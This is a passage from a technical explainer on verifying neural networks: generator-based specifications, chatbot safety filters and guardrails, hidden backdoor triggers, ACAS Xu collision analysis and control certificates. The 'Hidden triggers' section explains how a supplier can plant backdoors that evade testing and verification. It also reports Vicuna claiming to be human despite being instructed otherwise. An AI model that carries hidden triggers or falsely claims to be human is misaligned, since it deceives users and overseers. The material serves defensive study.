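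| Distribution shift | Numbers that encode a shear (a slanting distortion) of one fixed digit | Digit classifier | The label stays correct |

This solves two problems at once. A box can now describe a car that is between 10 and 11 metres away, and with so few varying inputs, splitting the inputs works well, as it did for the cGAN networks in the competition. The condition can also follow the input. In the taxiing benchmark, the output $y$ must satisfy

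$$Ax + b + U_{\text{low}} \;\le\; y \;\le\; Ax + b + U_{\text{high}}$$

where $x$ holds the four inputs. The required output therefore changes across the box, and the specification no longer assumes one right answer for all of it. (It still concerns a single output, and small errors can build up over time as the controller steers the aircraft.)

However, the safety argument now depends on the generator. The proof covers every image that $g$ produces from $Z$. To apply it to real images, an engineer needs two further facts that the verifier doesn't check.

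The generator must be able to produce the images that the camera will capture. Two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent everything about the taxiway's surroundings. If the training photographs contained no snow, probably no setting of those numbers produces snow, and the proof omits snowy scenes without warning.

The generated image must also match the numbers it was generated from. If the generator draws a car at 12 metres when given a distance of 10, a network that answers "10" passes and one that correctly answers "12" fails. The cGAN benchmark is especially vulnerable to this error because its distance estimator is the discriminator, which was trained with and against the generator, so both networks can learn the same wrong distance. The language model that turns each sentence into numbers is a similar weak point in the sentence filter.

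An engineer can test the first assumption by adding a small box around each generated image and verifying $f(g(z) + d)$ for every $d$ with entries between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The proof then covers any photograph within $\epsilon$ of some generated image, and a search over $z$ shows how many photographs in a separate collection are covered. That coverage figure is again an estimate from a sample. The box also adds one input for every pixel, which loses much of the advantage of having few inputs.

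### What the specification language can express

The benchmark designers often had to change the network to fit the query language. For aircraft taxiing, the condition is a linear formula over both inputs and outputs, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a layer that computes the formula. For the power-grid benchmark, the limits to check involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express, so they built the checks into the network. In both cases the verifier analyses a different file from the one an operator would deploy, and a mistake in the conversion could make the proof irrelevant.

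VNN-LIB 2.0 removes the need for some of these workarounds. A query can name several networks, give each more than one input or output, and refer to values in hidden layers. A generator and a controller can stay in separate files, with equations that connect the generator's output to the controller's input. A query can also declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights. After retraining or quantisation, a verifier can then prove that the new network's outputs stay within a set distance of the old one's.

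Version 2.0 has the same arithmetic as version 1.0, so sines and cosines still have to go inside a network. Tools may also support only part of the language, and they can declare, for instance, that they accept only queries about a single network. Engineers can now compare two runs or two networks precisely, but even in the richer language they have no formula for "this image shows a pedestrian".

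### Hidden triggers

All the failures so far can happen by accident. A supplier can also plant one. Suppose a classifier has ten inputs between −1 and 1, and the supplier adds one hidden unit that raises the score of a chosen class by

$$100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10} - 9.9)$$

The unit is off unless all ten inputs are above 0.9 and their sum exceeds 9.9. A random input switches it on with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, so testing won't find it. Local robustness proofs won't find it either, because plain interval arithmetic is enough to show that the unit is off throughout a small box around an ordinary example, and every proof succeeds as it did before. A query over the whole input space would reveal the unit, because the sum can reach 10 there.

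Anyone who read the weights might notice such a unit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a supplier can hide a backdoor far better than this. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone who has the key can switch the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. Their two kinds of construction each depend on a standard assumption in cryptography or complexity theory.

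One backdoor works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The supplier adds a check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input, and anyone who can produce a valid signature can control the output. Without the signing key, no efficient method can find any input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. A person who inspects the weights might still recognise the signature check.

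The other construction also withstands inspection, since no efficient method can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random. For cosine units, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For ReLUs, it assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random graph. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) stresses the restriction to a single layer, while *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors in deep networks that stay hidden from someone who can read every weight.

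This is consistent with the theorems about complete verifiers. The triggered inputs lie close to ordinary ones, so some may fall inside a box that a verifier checks. A complete verifier would eventually find a counterexample there, but Goldwasser and colleagues rule out a method that always does so quickly.

The result also affects honest suppliers. Suppose an honest training procedure produces robust networks, and someone can plant a backdoor of the second kind in them. If a sound verifier could quickly prove the honest networks robust, its failure on the altered ones would reveal the backdoor, which would contradict the theorem. So the verifier must also run out of time on nearly all the honest networks. Conversely, where certified training makes proofs quick, a "safe" verdict rules out every trigger inside the box, however well hidden.

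A trigger may lie outside the box. Many known attacks use a small patch that changes a few pixels completely, and Meng and colleagues note that robustness to one patch pattern doesn't carry over to another. A verifier can cover all patterns at a given position in one query by letting every pixel in the patch take any value while the rest of the image stays fixed. A 3 × 3 patch has 900 possible positions on a 32 × 32 image, so this takes 900 queries per image, and the results don't cover other images or larger patches.

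Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers from the customer. This works if the customer only rents computing power, but not if the customer relies on the supplier to design the training. Randomised smoothing removes triggers that are small compared with the noise, but a supplier who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. Further training by the customer may not help, because a supplier can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged, without changing its outputs.

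The strongest protection is a rule that a verifier can prove over the entire input space, because then no trigger can make the real-number network break it. The collision advisor has only five inputs, so engineers can hope to write and prove such rules for it. For an image classifier, they would first need a rule that gives the right answer for every image.

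## Verifying a filter for unsafe sentences

A company that runs a chatbot may want it to refuse medical questions, or to say that it is a machine whenever a user asks. Instructing the chatbot doesn't always work. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, told Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, to give a fixed reply whenever someone asked what it was. It did so for only 58% of such questions, and at least five times it claimed to be human. A small classifier can instead read each message first and flag the ones that need special handling. On the same test questions, a classifier trained to recognize them caught 91%.

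The competition's safeNLP benchmark requires proofs about two such classifiers, one for each kind of question. As with photographs, nobody can write a formula for the sentences that the filter should flag. A word also can't change by a small amount, as a pixel can, so the designers first have to turn sentences into numbers.

### From a sentence to a query

The medical data consist of 2,917 queries, about half of them medical. The other dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, clearly or ambiguously, whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers call the sentences that the filter should flag positive. As Kaulen and colleagues report, they build each query as follows:

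1. Take a positive sentence, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants of it. Simple rules add typing errors ("Are you a rboot?") or drop, repeat and reorder words, and Vicuna rephrases the whole sentence.
3. Run each variant through Sentence-BERT, an encoder, which is a language model that turns a sentence into a point. Here each point has 30 coordinates. Training has taught the encoder to place sentences with similar meanings close together.
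4. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the variants. These limits define the input box.
5. Ask the verifier whether the classifier labels every point in the box positive.

Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, two outputs and about 4,200 parameters. The designers picked 1,080 boxes at random. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all of them within the 20-second limit, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

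The verifier settled every query, so a better one couldn't produce more proofs. In 61% of the boxes, the classifier mislabels at least one point, even though the designers trained it on the worst points an attack could find in such boxes.

But each of those counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers, and nobody has a way to turn such a list back into a sentence. A box contains infinitely many points, while there are only finitely many texts of a given length, so nearly all of its points come from no text. The 662 counterexamples therefore don't show that the filter misses any real sentence. The 418 proofs are easier to interpret because they cover every sentence the encoder places in the boxes they verify.

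The encoder determines which sentences those are, but the verifier does not analyze the encoder. The version of Sentence-BERT that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the classifier.

### The linear case

A filter with no hidden layer shows the problem most clearly. It computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the encoded sentence $h$ and flags the sentence if the score is positive. Let the box have centre $c$ and half-widths $r$. Interval arithmetic, which is exact for a single weighted sum, gives the limits of the score over the whole box:

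$$\max = w \cdot c + b + \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i, \qquad \min = w \cdot c + b - \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$$

The filter flags every point in the box if the minimum is positive and none if the maximum is negative. A computer finds both values almost instantly, without splitting anything.

Suppose an encoder with two coordinates places three variants of a sentence at (0, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1), and the score is $h_2 - h_1 + \tfrac12$. Every variant scores ½, so the filter flags all three. The smallest box around them is the unit square, with centre (½, ½) and half-widths of ½. The score is ½ at the centre and falls by ½ + ½, to −½, at the corner (1, 0). The verifier correctly returns "unsafe", although none of the variants is near that corner.

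Casadio and colleagues remove some of these empty corners by rotating the coordinates so that the axes follow the directions in which the points vary most. In the example, one axis would run along the diagonal, and the box would shrink to the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score is ½ everywhere on that line, so the proof succeeds.

The engineer can't use either calculation to predict which point the next user's wording will map to. It might map to (1, 1.1), where the score is 0.6, or to (1.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.2 and the filter misses the sentence. Both points are outside the box, so even a successful proof doesn't cover them.

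### Small boxes, large boxes and new wordings

Casadio and colleagues generated a new set of rewordings of the positive sentences, 144,500 for the questions about machines and 11,209 for the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside at least one box. The next table compares the percentage of rewordings that did with the percentage of boxes that ERAN, an incomplete verifier, could verify for an ordinarily trained classifier.

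| Boxes | Machine questions: boxes proved | Machine questions: new wordings inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: new wordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence ± 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Each sentence ± 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Around each sentence's variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around all positive sentences | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

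In the third row, the variants of the machine questions come from word-level rules, and those of the medical questions come from Polyjuice, a model that rewrites sentences. An algorithm first shrank the single box in the last row by moving its sides inwards to exclude every known negative sentence.

ERAN could verify nearly all of the smallest boxes, but for the medical data those boxes contained only ten of the 11,209 new wordings. Even a proof rate of 98% would therefore give users almost no assurance.

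Boxes around variants are a better compromise. On the medical data they contain about as many new wordings as the ±0.05 boxes, but ERAN proved ten times as many of them. They are easier to prove because their shape follows the way sentences vary, even though their average volume is about 200 times larger.

Adversarial training and a stronger verifier further increase the share of boxes proved. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 61.57% of the medical variant boxes for the ordinary classifier and 82.24% for one trained against attacks inside those boxes. On the adversarially trained classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% and ERAN 57.36%, so many of ERAN's failures came from loose bounds. The machine questions remained harder, though similar training raised Marabou's share from 11.69% to 45.12%.

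Even if every medical box were proved, 71% of the new wordings would be outside all of them. Coverage of real users' sentences is probably lower than the remaining 29%, because the new wordings were made from the same sentences as the boxes, with similar tools, and real users start from neither. The 29% also includes wordings in boxes that no verifier could prove.

An operator would gain nothing by checking whether each incoming message falls in a proved box, because the proof would show only that the classifier flags the message, which the operator can learn by running the classifier.

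### Variants that change the meaning

The method assumes that every variant belongs to the same class as the original. Casadio and colleagues had two people check 290 pairs of sentences. One person judged that 20% of Vicuna's rewordings of the machine questions no longer belonged to the original class, and the other judged that 24% didn't. For the medical questions, the figures were 4% and 0%, although the second person was unsure about another 26%. The two often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so these percentages are rough.

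Some of the failures are easy to see. The medical post "Hair loss!" became "Baldness is upon thee!" In another example, a user says that they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. Vicuna's version is "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human.

If a box contains a sentence of the other class, a successful proof guarantees that the filter misclassifies that sentence, as it did for the altered digits. Casadio and colleagues call the share of boxes with such a sentence the embedding error, and want researchers to report it next to the share of boxes proved. A verifier can't measure the embedding error, because the correct class depends on what the sentence means to a reader.

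They also try to remove bad variants automatically by keeping only those whose encoded points lie in roughly the same direction from the origin as the original sentence's. But this test relies on the encoder, which may be the component at fault. The test kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of the machine questions with Sentence-BERT and 82% with a larger encoder.

For a safety filter, these errors are the less dangerous kind. The designers build boxes only around positive sentences, so a proof rules out missed questions inside the box, and a stray negative sentence leads only to a false alarm. However, a classifier that flags every message would pass all 1,080 queries, and training against attacks inside the boxes moves a classifier some way in that direction. On the machine questions, this training raised the share that the filter caught from 91% to 99%, but lowered the share of its flags that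 were correct from 96% to 85%. With the largest encoder, the trained filter caught 99.8% of the questions, but only 60% of its flags were correct.

### The same check on larger guardrails

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the linear check to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each ends in a linear score followed by a sigmoid, which maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid is increasing, its output is above a threshold $\tau$ exactly when the score is above $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$, so the formula for the minimum still gives an exact answer.

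Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each of three guardrail models and recorded the numbers that reach the last layer. They then drew either one rotated box around all of these numbers or several boxes around clusters. Every configuration had a counterexample in every model, and they conclude that all three have safety holes.

Running the prompts through the classifier was enough to show that the guardrails miss some toxic ones. Some of the 10,000 prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below any of the thresholds. A box fails verification if it contains even one missed prompt, so the single boxes were certain to fail once those scores were known. Kezins and colleagues take the missed prompts as confirmation that the counterexamples are not just an effect of loose boxes. The prompts confirm that misses exist, but not that the particular points found by the verifier correspond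 to any text.

The experiment says more about boxes in high dimensions. In a trial with 9,900 prompts inside the box and 100 held back, GPT-2's box contained 83% of the held-back prompts and Llama's only 23%. Much of this is simple arithmetic. In any one coordinate, a new prompt has a chance of 2 in 9,901 of being lower or higher than all the earlier ones. If the $n$ coordinates were independent, it would fall inside the box with probability

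$$\Big(1 - \frac{2}{9901}\Big)^{n}$$

which is 86% for GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 44% for Llama's 4,096. Real coordinates aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a box can miss most new prompts even when it encloses thousands of old ones.

As the number of coordinates $n$ grows, the lowest-scoring corner of the box also moves further from anything a prompt would produce. If every coordinate affects the score equally and varies uniformly and independently across its range, the lowest score in the box is $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations below the average. That is 9.5 standard deviations for the 30 coordinates in safeNLP and 111 for Llama. A large box can therefore fail verification because of points that are nothing like real text, while most real prompts lie outside it.

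Kezins and colleagues also replace the boxes with normal distributions fitted to the toxic prompts. The score of a random point then follows a normal distribution too, so a simple formula gives the probability that it exceeds the threshold. This probability was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised the probability to 100%, but the share of flags that were correct on test prompts fell from 93% to 63%. As with conformal prediction, these probabilities don't cover prompts that an attacker chooses, and the fit may be poor even for ordinary prompts. Llama's guardrail caught all 100 toxic test prompts despite its 80% probability, and its fitted distribution had to ignore every correlation between coordinates.

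Activation probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal values as input while it runs. They are often linear, in which case the linear formula applies to them too. For the same number of input coordinates, checking a probe takes no longer on a very large model than on a small one. But the layers below the probe determine which texts produce values inside the box, and a proof about the probe alone doesn't cover those layers.

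### Proofs that start from text

Kezins and colleagues describe proving properties of a guardrail with its encoder included as an open problem. Researchers have verified entire text classifiers, but most of those in Casadio and colleagues' survey are small, and none is a deployed filter.

The approach closest to real text allows each word to be replaced by others from a fixed list. Robin Jia and colleagues (2019) used it on classifiers with about 100,000 parameters, including one for film reviews. The verifier looks up the vectors for all the permitted words at each position and computes a box that contains them. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, and one proof covers them all. The boxes include every listed version, which removes one of the gaps in safeNLP. The proof doesn't cover a question phrased in a new way, and a listed word can still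 change the right answer. In tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, for example, replacing "good" with "best" can change the answer.

The largest networks in the survey with deterministic proofs are transformers with about a million parameters. Those proofs cover small changes to the word vectors, but not rewordings. Du and colleagues (2021) produced the only earlier work in the survey with a safety-related dataset. They verified toxic-comment classifiers with about 100,000 parameters, also only for small changes to the vectors. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but has worked on models with about a billion parameters.

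*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier for models that write text, not for filters. For a given prompt, the verifier explores the responses the model could produce and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response meets a condition. Since it runs the model on an actual prompt, it needs no box and has no embedding gap, but each result covers only that prompt.

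## Verified networks inside control systems

The inputs to an aircraft collision advisor have a clear meaning, unlike those to a sentence filter, so engineers can write rules for it directly. But each rule covers a single piece of advice, and an aircraft may follow dozens of them during one encounter. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, which is the network together with the physical system it controls.

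### The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 networks, which need less than three megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs:

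- $\rho$, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- $\theta$, the direction of the intruder, measured from the heading of the aircraft that carries the system, called the ownship
- $\psi$, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, the two speeds

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

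Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which makes 186 queries. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800, \quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

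Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on.

The proof shows that the network advises a turn in every such encounter. It doesn't show that the turn goes the right way, or what the network will advise a second later. The turn also comes too late to help. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass in less than a second, during which a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, then whatever the network advises, they will come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Property 5 requires a strong right turn even later, when an intruder at the same altitude is 250 to 400 feet away and the near collision is already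 happening.

A counterexample to one of these properties isn't always a fault in the network. Property 2 states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, but they report that the behaviour is acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a disagreement between the network and the original table, which was to be fixed by retraining.

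### How good decisions add up to a collision

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight at each other and will meet in ten seconds, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second. If the ownship makes a strong turn in either direction for the whole ten seconds, it ends up about 2,500 feet to the side of the intruder's path. But if the advice alternates between strong left and strong right every second, the ownship's heading never changes by more than 3 degrees, and it ends up only about 260 feet to the side. That is a near mid-air collision, which holding either turn would have avoided.

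A rule like property 3 would accept all ten decisions, even if it covered longer distances. The bias towards repeating the last advisory makes such switching less likely but doesn't rule it out. Other decisions are safe only if the right advice follows. "Clear of conflict" may be safe 20 seconds before a possible collision if the network advises a turn soon enough afterwards.

### Searching backwards from a collision

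Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks in closed loop over their full range of speeds. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and that the ownship also keeps its speed, measures everything exactly, and follows each advisory immediately at exactly the stated turn rate. Real flights are less predictable, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks, much stronger than a proof of safety would be in their favour.

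Most encounters never come close to a collision, so a search that starts from every possible encounter wastes most of its effort. Bak and Tran start from the collisions and work backwards:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, the previous advisory, and whether their altitudes are converging. The coarsest division has 1,267,200 sets.
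2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. This is possible because, at a fixed turn rate, the motion over one second is a linear function of the positions and velocities.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep the states for which a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until there are none left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

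If the search gets that far back, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision, but only for networks with rounded inputs. Bak and Tran therefore replay the encounter with the original networks. If no collision occurs, they make the grid finer and search again. The method only runs the networks, so it needs no output bounds and works for any architecture. However, if the search finds no path, this proves safety only for the system with rounded inputs.

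The first search found collisions in under a minute, and the same collisions occurred with the original networks. In one, the networks advise a turn as soon as a fast intruder is in range, but the ownship is slow and the aircraft still collide. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks steer it back into a collision that would not have happened without their advice.

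In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship. The intruder has barely moved relative to the ownship, but $\theta$ jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, from one end of the input range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A local robustness proof would probably miss it, because a small box around an input with $\theta$ near $-\pi$ contains no inputs with $\theta$ near $\pi$.

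Random testing finds few of these cases. In Bak and Tran's simulations, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes converged. Most collisions were between a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, every ownship that collided was flying at 452 feet per second or slower, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

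For ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search proved the system with rounded inputs safe in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found a collision that also occurred with the original networks. The proof could miss collisions, because Bak and Tran check for them only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. This limitation doesn't invalidate the collisions that the search found.

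Bak and Tran's results show that these networks can steer an aircraft with perfect sensors into a collision, even though Katz and colleagues had proved most of the single-decision properties they tested. The results don't show that any aircraft in service has the same fault, because Bak and Tran tested networks from an early prototype, not the table that the networks approximate or any later version of the system. They also don't give a collision rate, because the search didn't account for how likely each encounter is.

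### Certificates for a whole region

An engineer can avoid tracing every path by proving a claim about one step that implies safety for all later steps. Let $x$ be the state of a system (its positions and speeds, for example), and let $f(x)$ be its state one control step later, with the controller in charge. A barrier function $B$ assigns a number to each state, and the states with $B(x) \ge 0$ form the certified set. The barrier function has to meet two conditions:

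- Every state with $B(x) \ge 0$ satisfies the safety limits.
- If $B(x) \ge 0$, then $B(f(x)) \ge 0$.

The second condition, called forward invariance, is that a system in the certified set is still in it after one step. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it. The ACAS Xu properties include no such condition, because they don't refer to where the aircraft will be next.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step:

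$$V(f(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region except the target}$$

If the region includes all states with $V(x) < c$, a system that starts in that set never leaves it. Under mild technical conditions, the system also approaches the target. Either function can be a trained network.

A one-dimensional example shows what the verifier has to check. Let $x$ be a cart's distance from its target, which must stay between −3 and 3. Without control, the distance grows by half at each step. The controller pushes back by at most 1:

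$$x^+ = 1.5x + u(x), \qquad u(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

Here $x^+$ is the next state. When $x$ is between −1 and 1, the push is $-x$, and outside that range it stays at −1 or 1. Some states within the limits are unsafe. For example, a cart at 2.5 moves to 2.75, which is still allowed, but then exceeds the limit at 3.125.

Take $|x| \le 1.5$ as the certified set, with the barrier function

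$$B(x) = 1.5 - |x| = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first condition holds because 1.5 is less than 3. For forward invariance, there are three pieces to check:

- If $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $x^+ = 0.5x$, which is between −0.5 and 0.5.
- If $x$ is between 1 and 1.5, then $x^+ = 1.5x - 1$, which is between 0.5 and 1.25.
- If $x$ is between −1.5 and −1, the result mirrors the second case.

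The next state is never more than 1.25 from the target, so the cart can't leave the certified set.

To give this check to an ordinary verifier, an engineer joins everything into one network. The first layer computes the push, a linear layer computes $x^+$, and two copies of $B$ evaluate the current and the next state. A final ReLU takes the larger of two numbers, which turns the "if-then" condition into a single inequality:

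$$\max\big(-B(x),\; B(x^+)\big) > 0$$

This condition is slightly stricter than forward invariance because the next state must lie strictly inside the set. The left side is at least 0.1 everywhere from −3 to 3, so the condition holds.

The cersyve benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe is built the same way. It covers nine control tasks with two to six state dimensions, and each network contains the dynamics, the safety limits, the controller and the certificate. Two output inequalities, one for each property of the certificate, must hold over the whole bounded state space. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports verified certificates for all nine tasks.

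Someone still has to find a certificate that passes. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses a loop to search for one. A learner trains a candidate on a finite set of sample states, and a verifier either proves it or returns a counterexample, which the learner uses to improve the next candidate. If the learner proposed $|x| \le 2.5$ for the cart, the verifier could return $x = 2.5$, which moves outside that range to 2.75. The learner can be unreliable because a candidate is accepted only if the verifier proves it. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the same loop works for Lyapunov functions.

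The competition's Lyapunov benchmark is the drone network with 275 parameters described earlier. Each query covers a random ring of states, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. Leaving out the centre helps because the margin for a proof can shrink to nothing there. For the cart with $V(x) = |x|$, each step near the target reduces $V$ by $0.5|x|$, which approaches zero as $x$ does. On the ring from 0.1 to 1.5, every step reduces $V$ by at least 0.05, so the cart gets within 0.1 of the target in at most 28 steps. The proof doesn't cover what happens after that. Because the benchmark's rings are random, proving all of them might still leave gaps in the region.

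### Following a set of states forwards

If no certificate is available, a verifier can follow a set of starting states through time. It bounds the controller's output over the set, encloses every possible motion until the next control step, and repeats this with the enlarged set. The proof covers only those starting states and the length of time analyzed.

Small errors grow quickly because each step starts from the previous step's bounds. If the cart starts between −1 and 1, its true range after one step is −0.5 to 0.5. Because of the dependency problem, interval arithmetic gives −2.5 to 2.5, and −4.75 to 4.75 after another step. The system is settling down, but the bounds make it look out of control. To avoid this, tools keep formulas linking the controller's output to the state, much as symbolic interval propagation does within a network.

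ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems with computer control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The table shows the results of three tools on some of these benchmarks, with running times in seconds:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
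|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance for 5 s | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.5 |
| Drone reaches and holds an altitude | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | Proved, 412 | Proved, 135 | Unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | Proved, 2.3 | Proved, 22 | Proved, 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 | Proved, 825 |
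| Double pendulum, second controller | Refuted, 5.6 | Refuted, 1.2 | Refuted, 0.4 |
| Airplane stays within its limits for 2 s | Refuted, 6.8 | Refuted, 6.1 | Refuted, 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

These controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. They are difficult to verify because the verifier must repeat its calculation over many control steps and account for the physics of the system. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft, and this nonlinear condition has kept the benchmark unsolved. Simulations of the docking controller look stable, but the set of states that CORA computes grows too large to be useful.

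Larger starting sets make proofs much harder. CROWN-Reach divided the drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces to complete its proof. JuliaReach could prove the same claim only after making the range of every starting position and speed 100 times narrower. Training can also make verification easier, as it did for image classifiers. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the robot's standard controller but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

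Each result applies to one scenario. The car benchmark assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at a given rate, so the proof doesn't cover harder braking or another car cutting in.

### When the model of the system is wrong

The same network can be safe under one model of its surroundings and unsafe under another. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises climbs and descents, and the pilot has some choice in how hard to accelerate. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, the intruder starts about 130 feet below a descending ownship, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The next table shows the verdicts, on which CORA and CROWN-Reach agree:

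| Initial descent speed (feet per second) | Pilot uses the middle acceleration | Pilot uses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends entirely on how the pilot accelerates. A violation occurs when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so it isn't yet a near collision. The proof in the last column doesn't cover every pilot, because the benchmark includes all possible sequences of accelerations and the tools tested only two fixed strategies. The acceleration that brings the aircraft closest now may not be the worst over ten seconds, because it also changes the advice that follows.

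The timing assumed for the controller can also reverse a verification result. For a single pendulum, the three tools in the earlier table proved that the controller meets its specification if it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues report a violation under that assumption.

The cart's certificate shows how much error a proof can tolerate. At the edge of the certified set, the cart moves from 1.5 to 1.25, which leaves a margin of 0.25. The set stops being invariant if any one of these limits is exceeded:

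| Source of error | Largest error the certificate tolerates |
|---|---|
| Disturbance, such as a gust of wind, at each step | 0.25 |
| Error in the measured position | 0.75 |
| Growth factor, modelled as 1.5 | 1.67 |

With a measurement error of 0.8, for example, a cart at 1.5 can appear to be at 0.7, so the controller pushes back by only 0.7 and the cart moves to 1.55. If the true growth factor is 1.7, the cart also moves from 1.5 to 1.55, and then drifts further away at every step. One error also reduces how much of another the system can tolerate. With a growth factor of 1.6, the certificate holds only for disturbances of up to 0.1.

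A verifier can include such errors in the proof by treating them as extra inputs with their own ranges. If the disturbance may be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, the verifier checks whether the cart stays in the set for every state and every disturbance in that range. The added input dimensions make the query harder to solve, and the verifier cannot check whether real gusts stay within 0.2.

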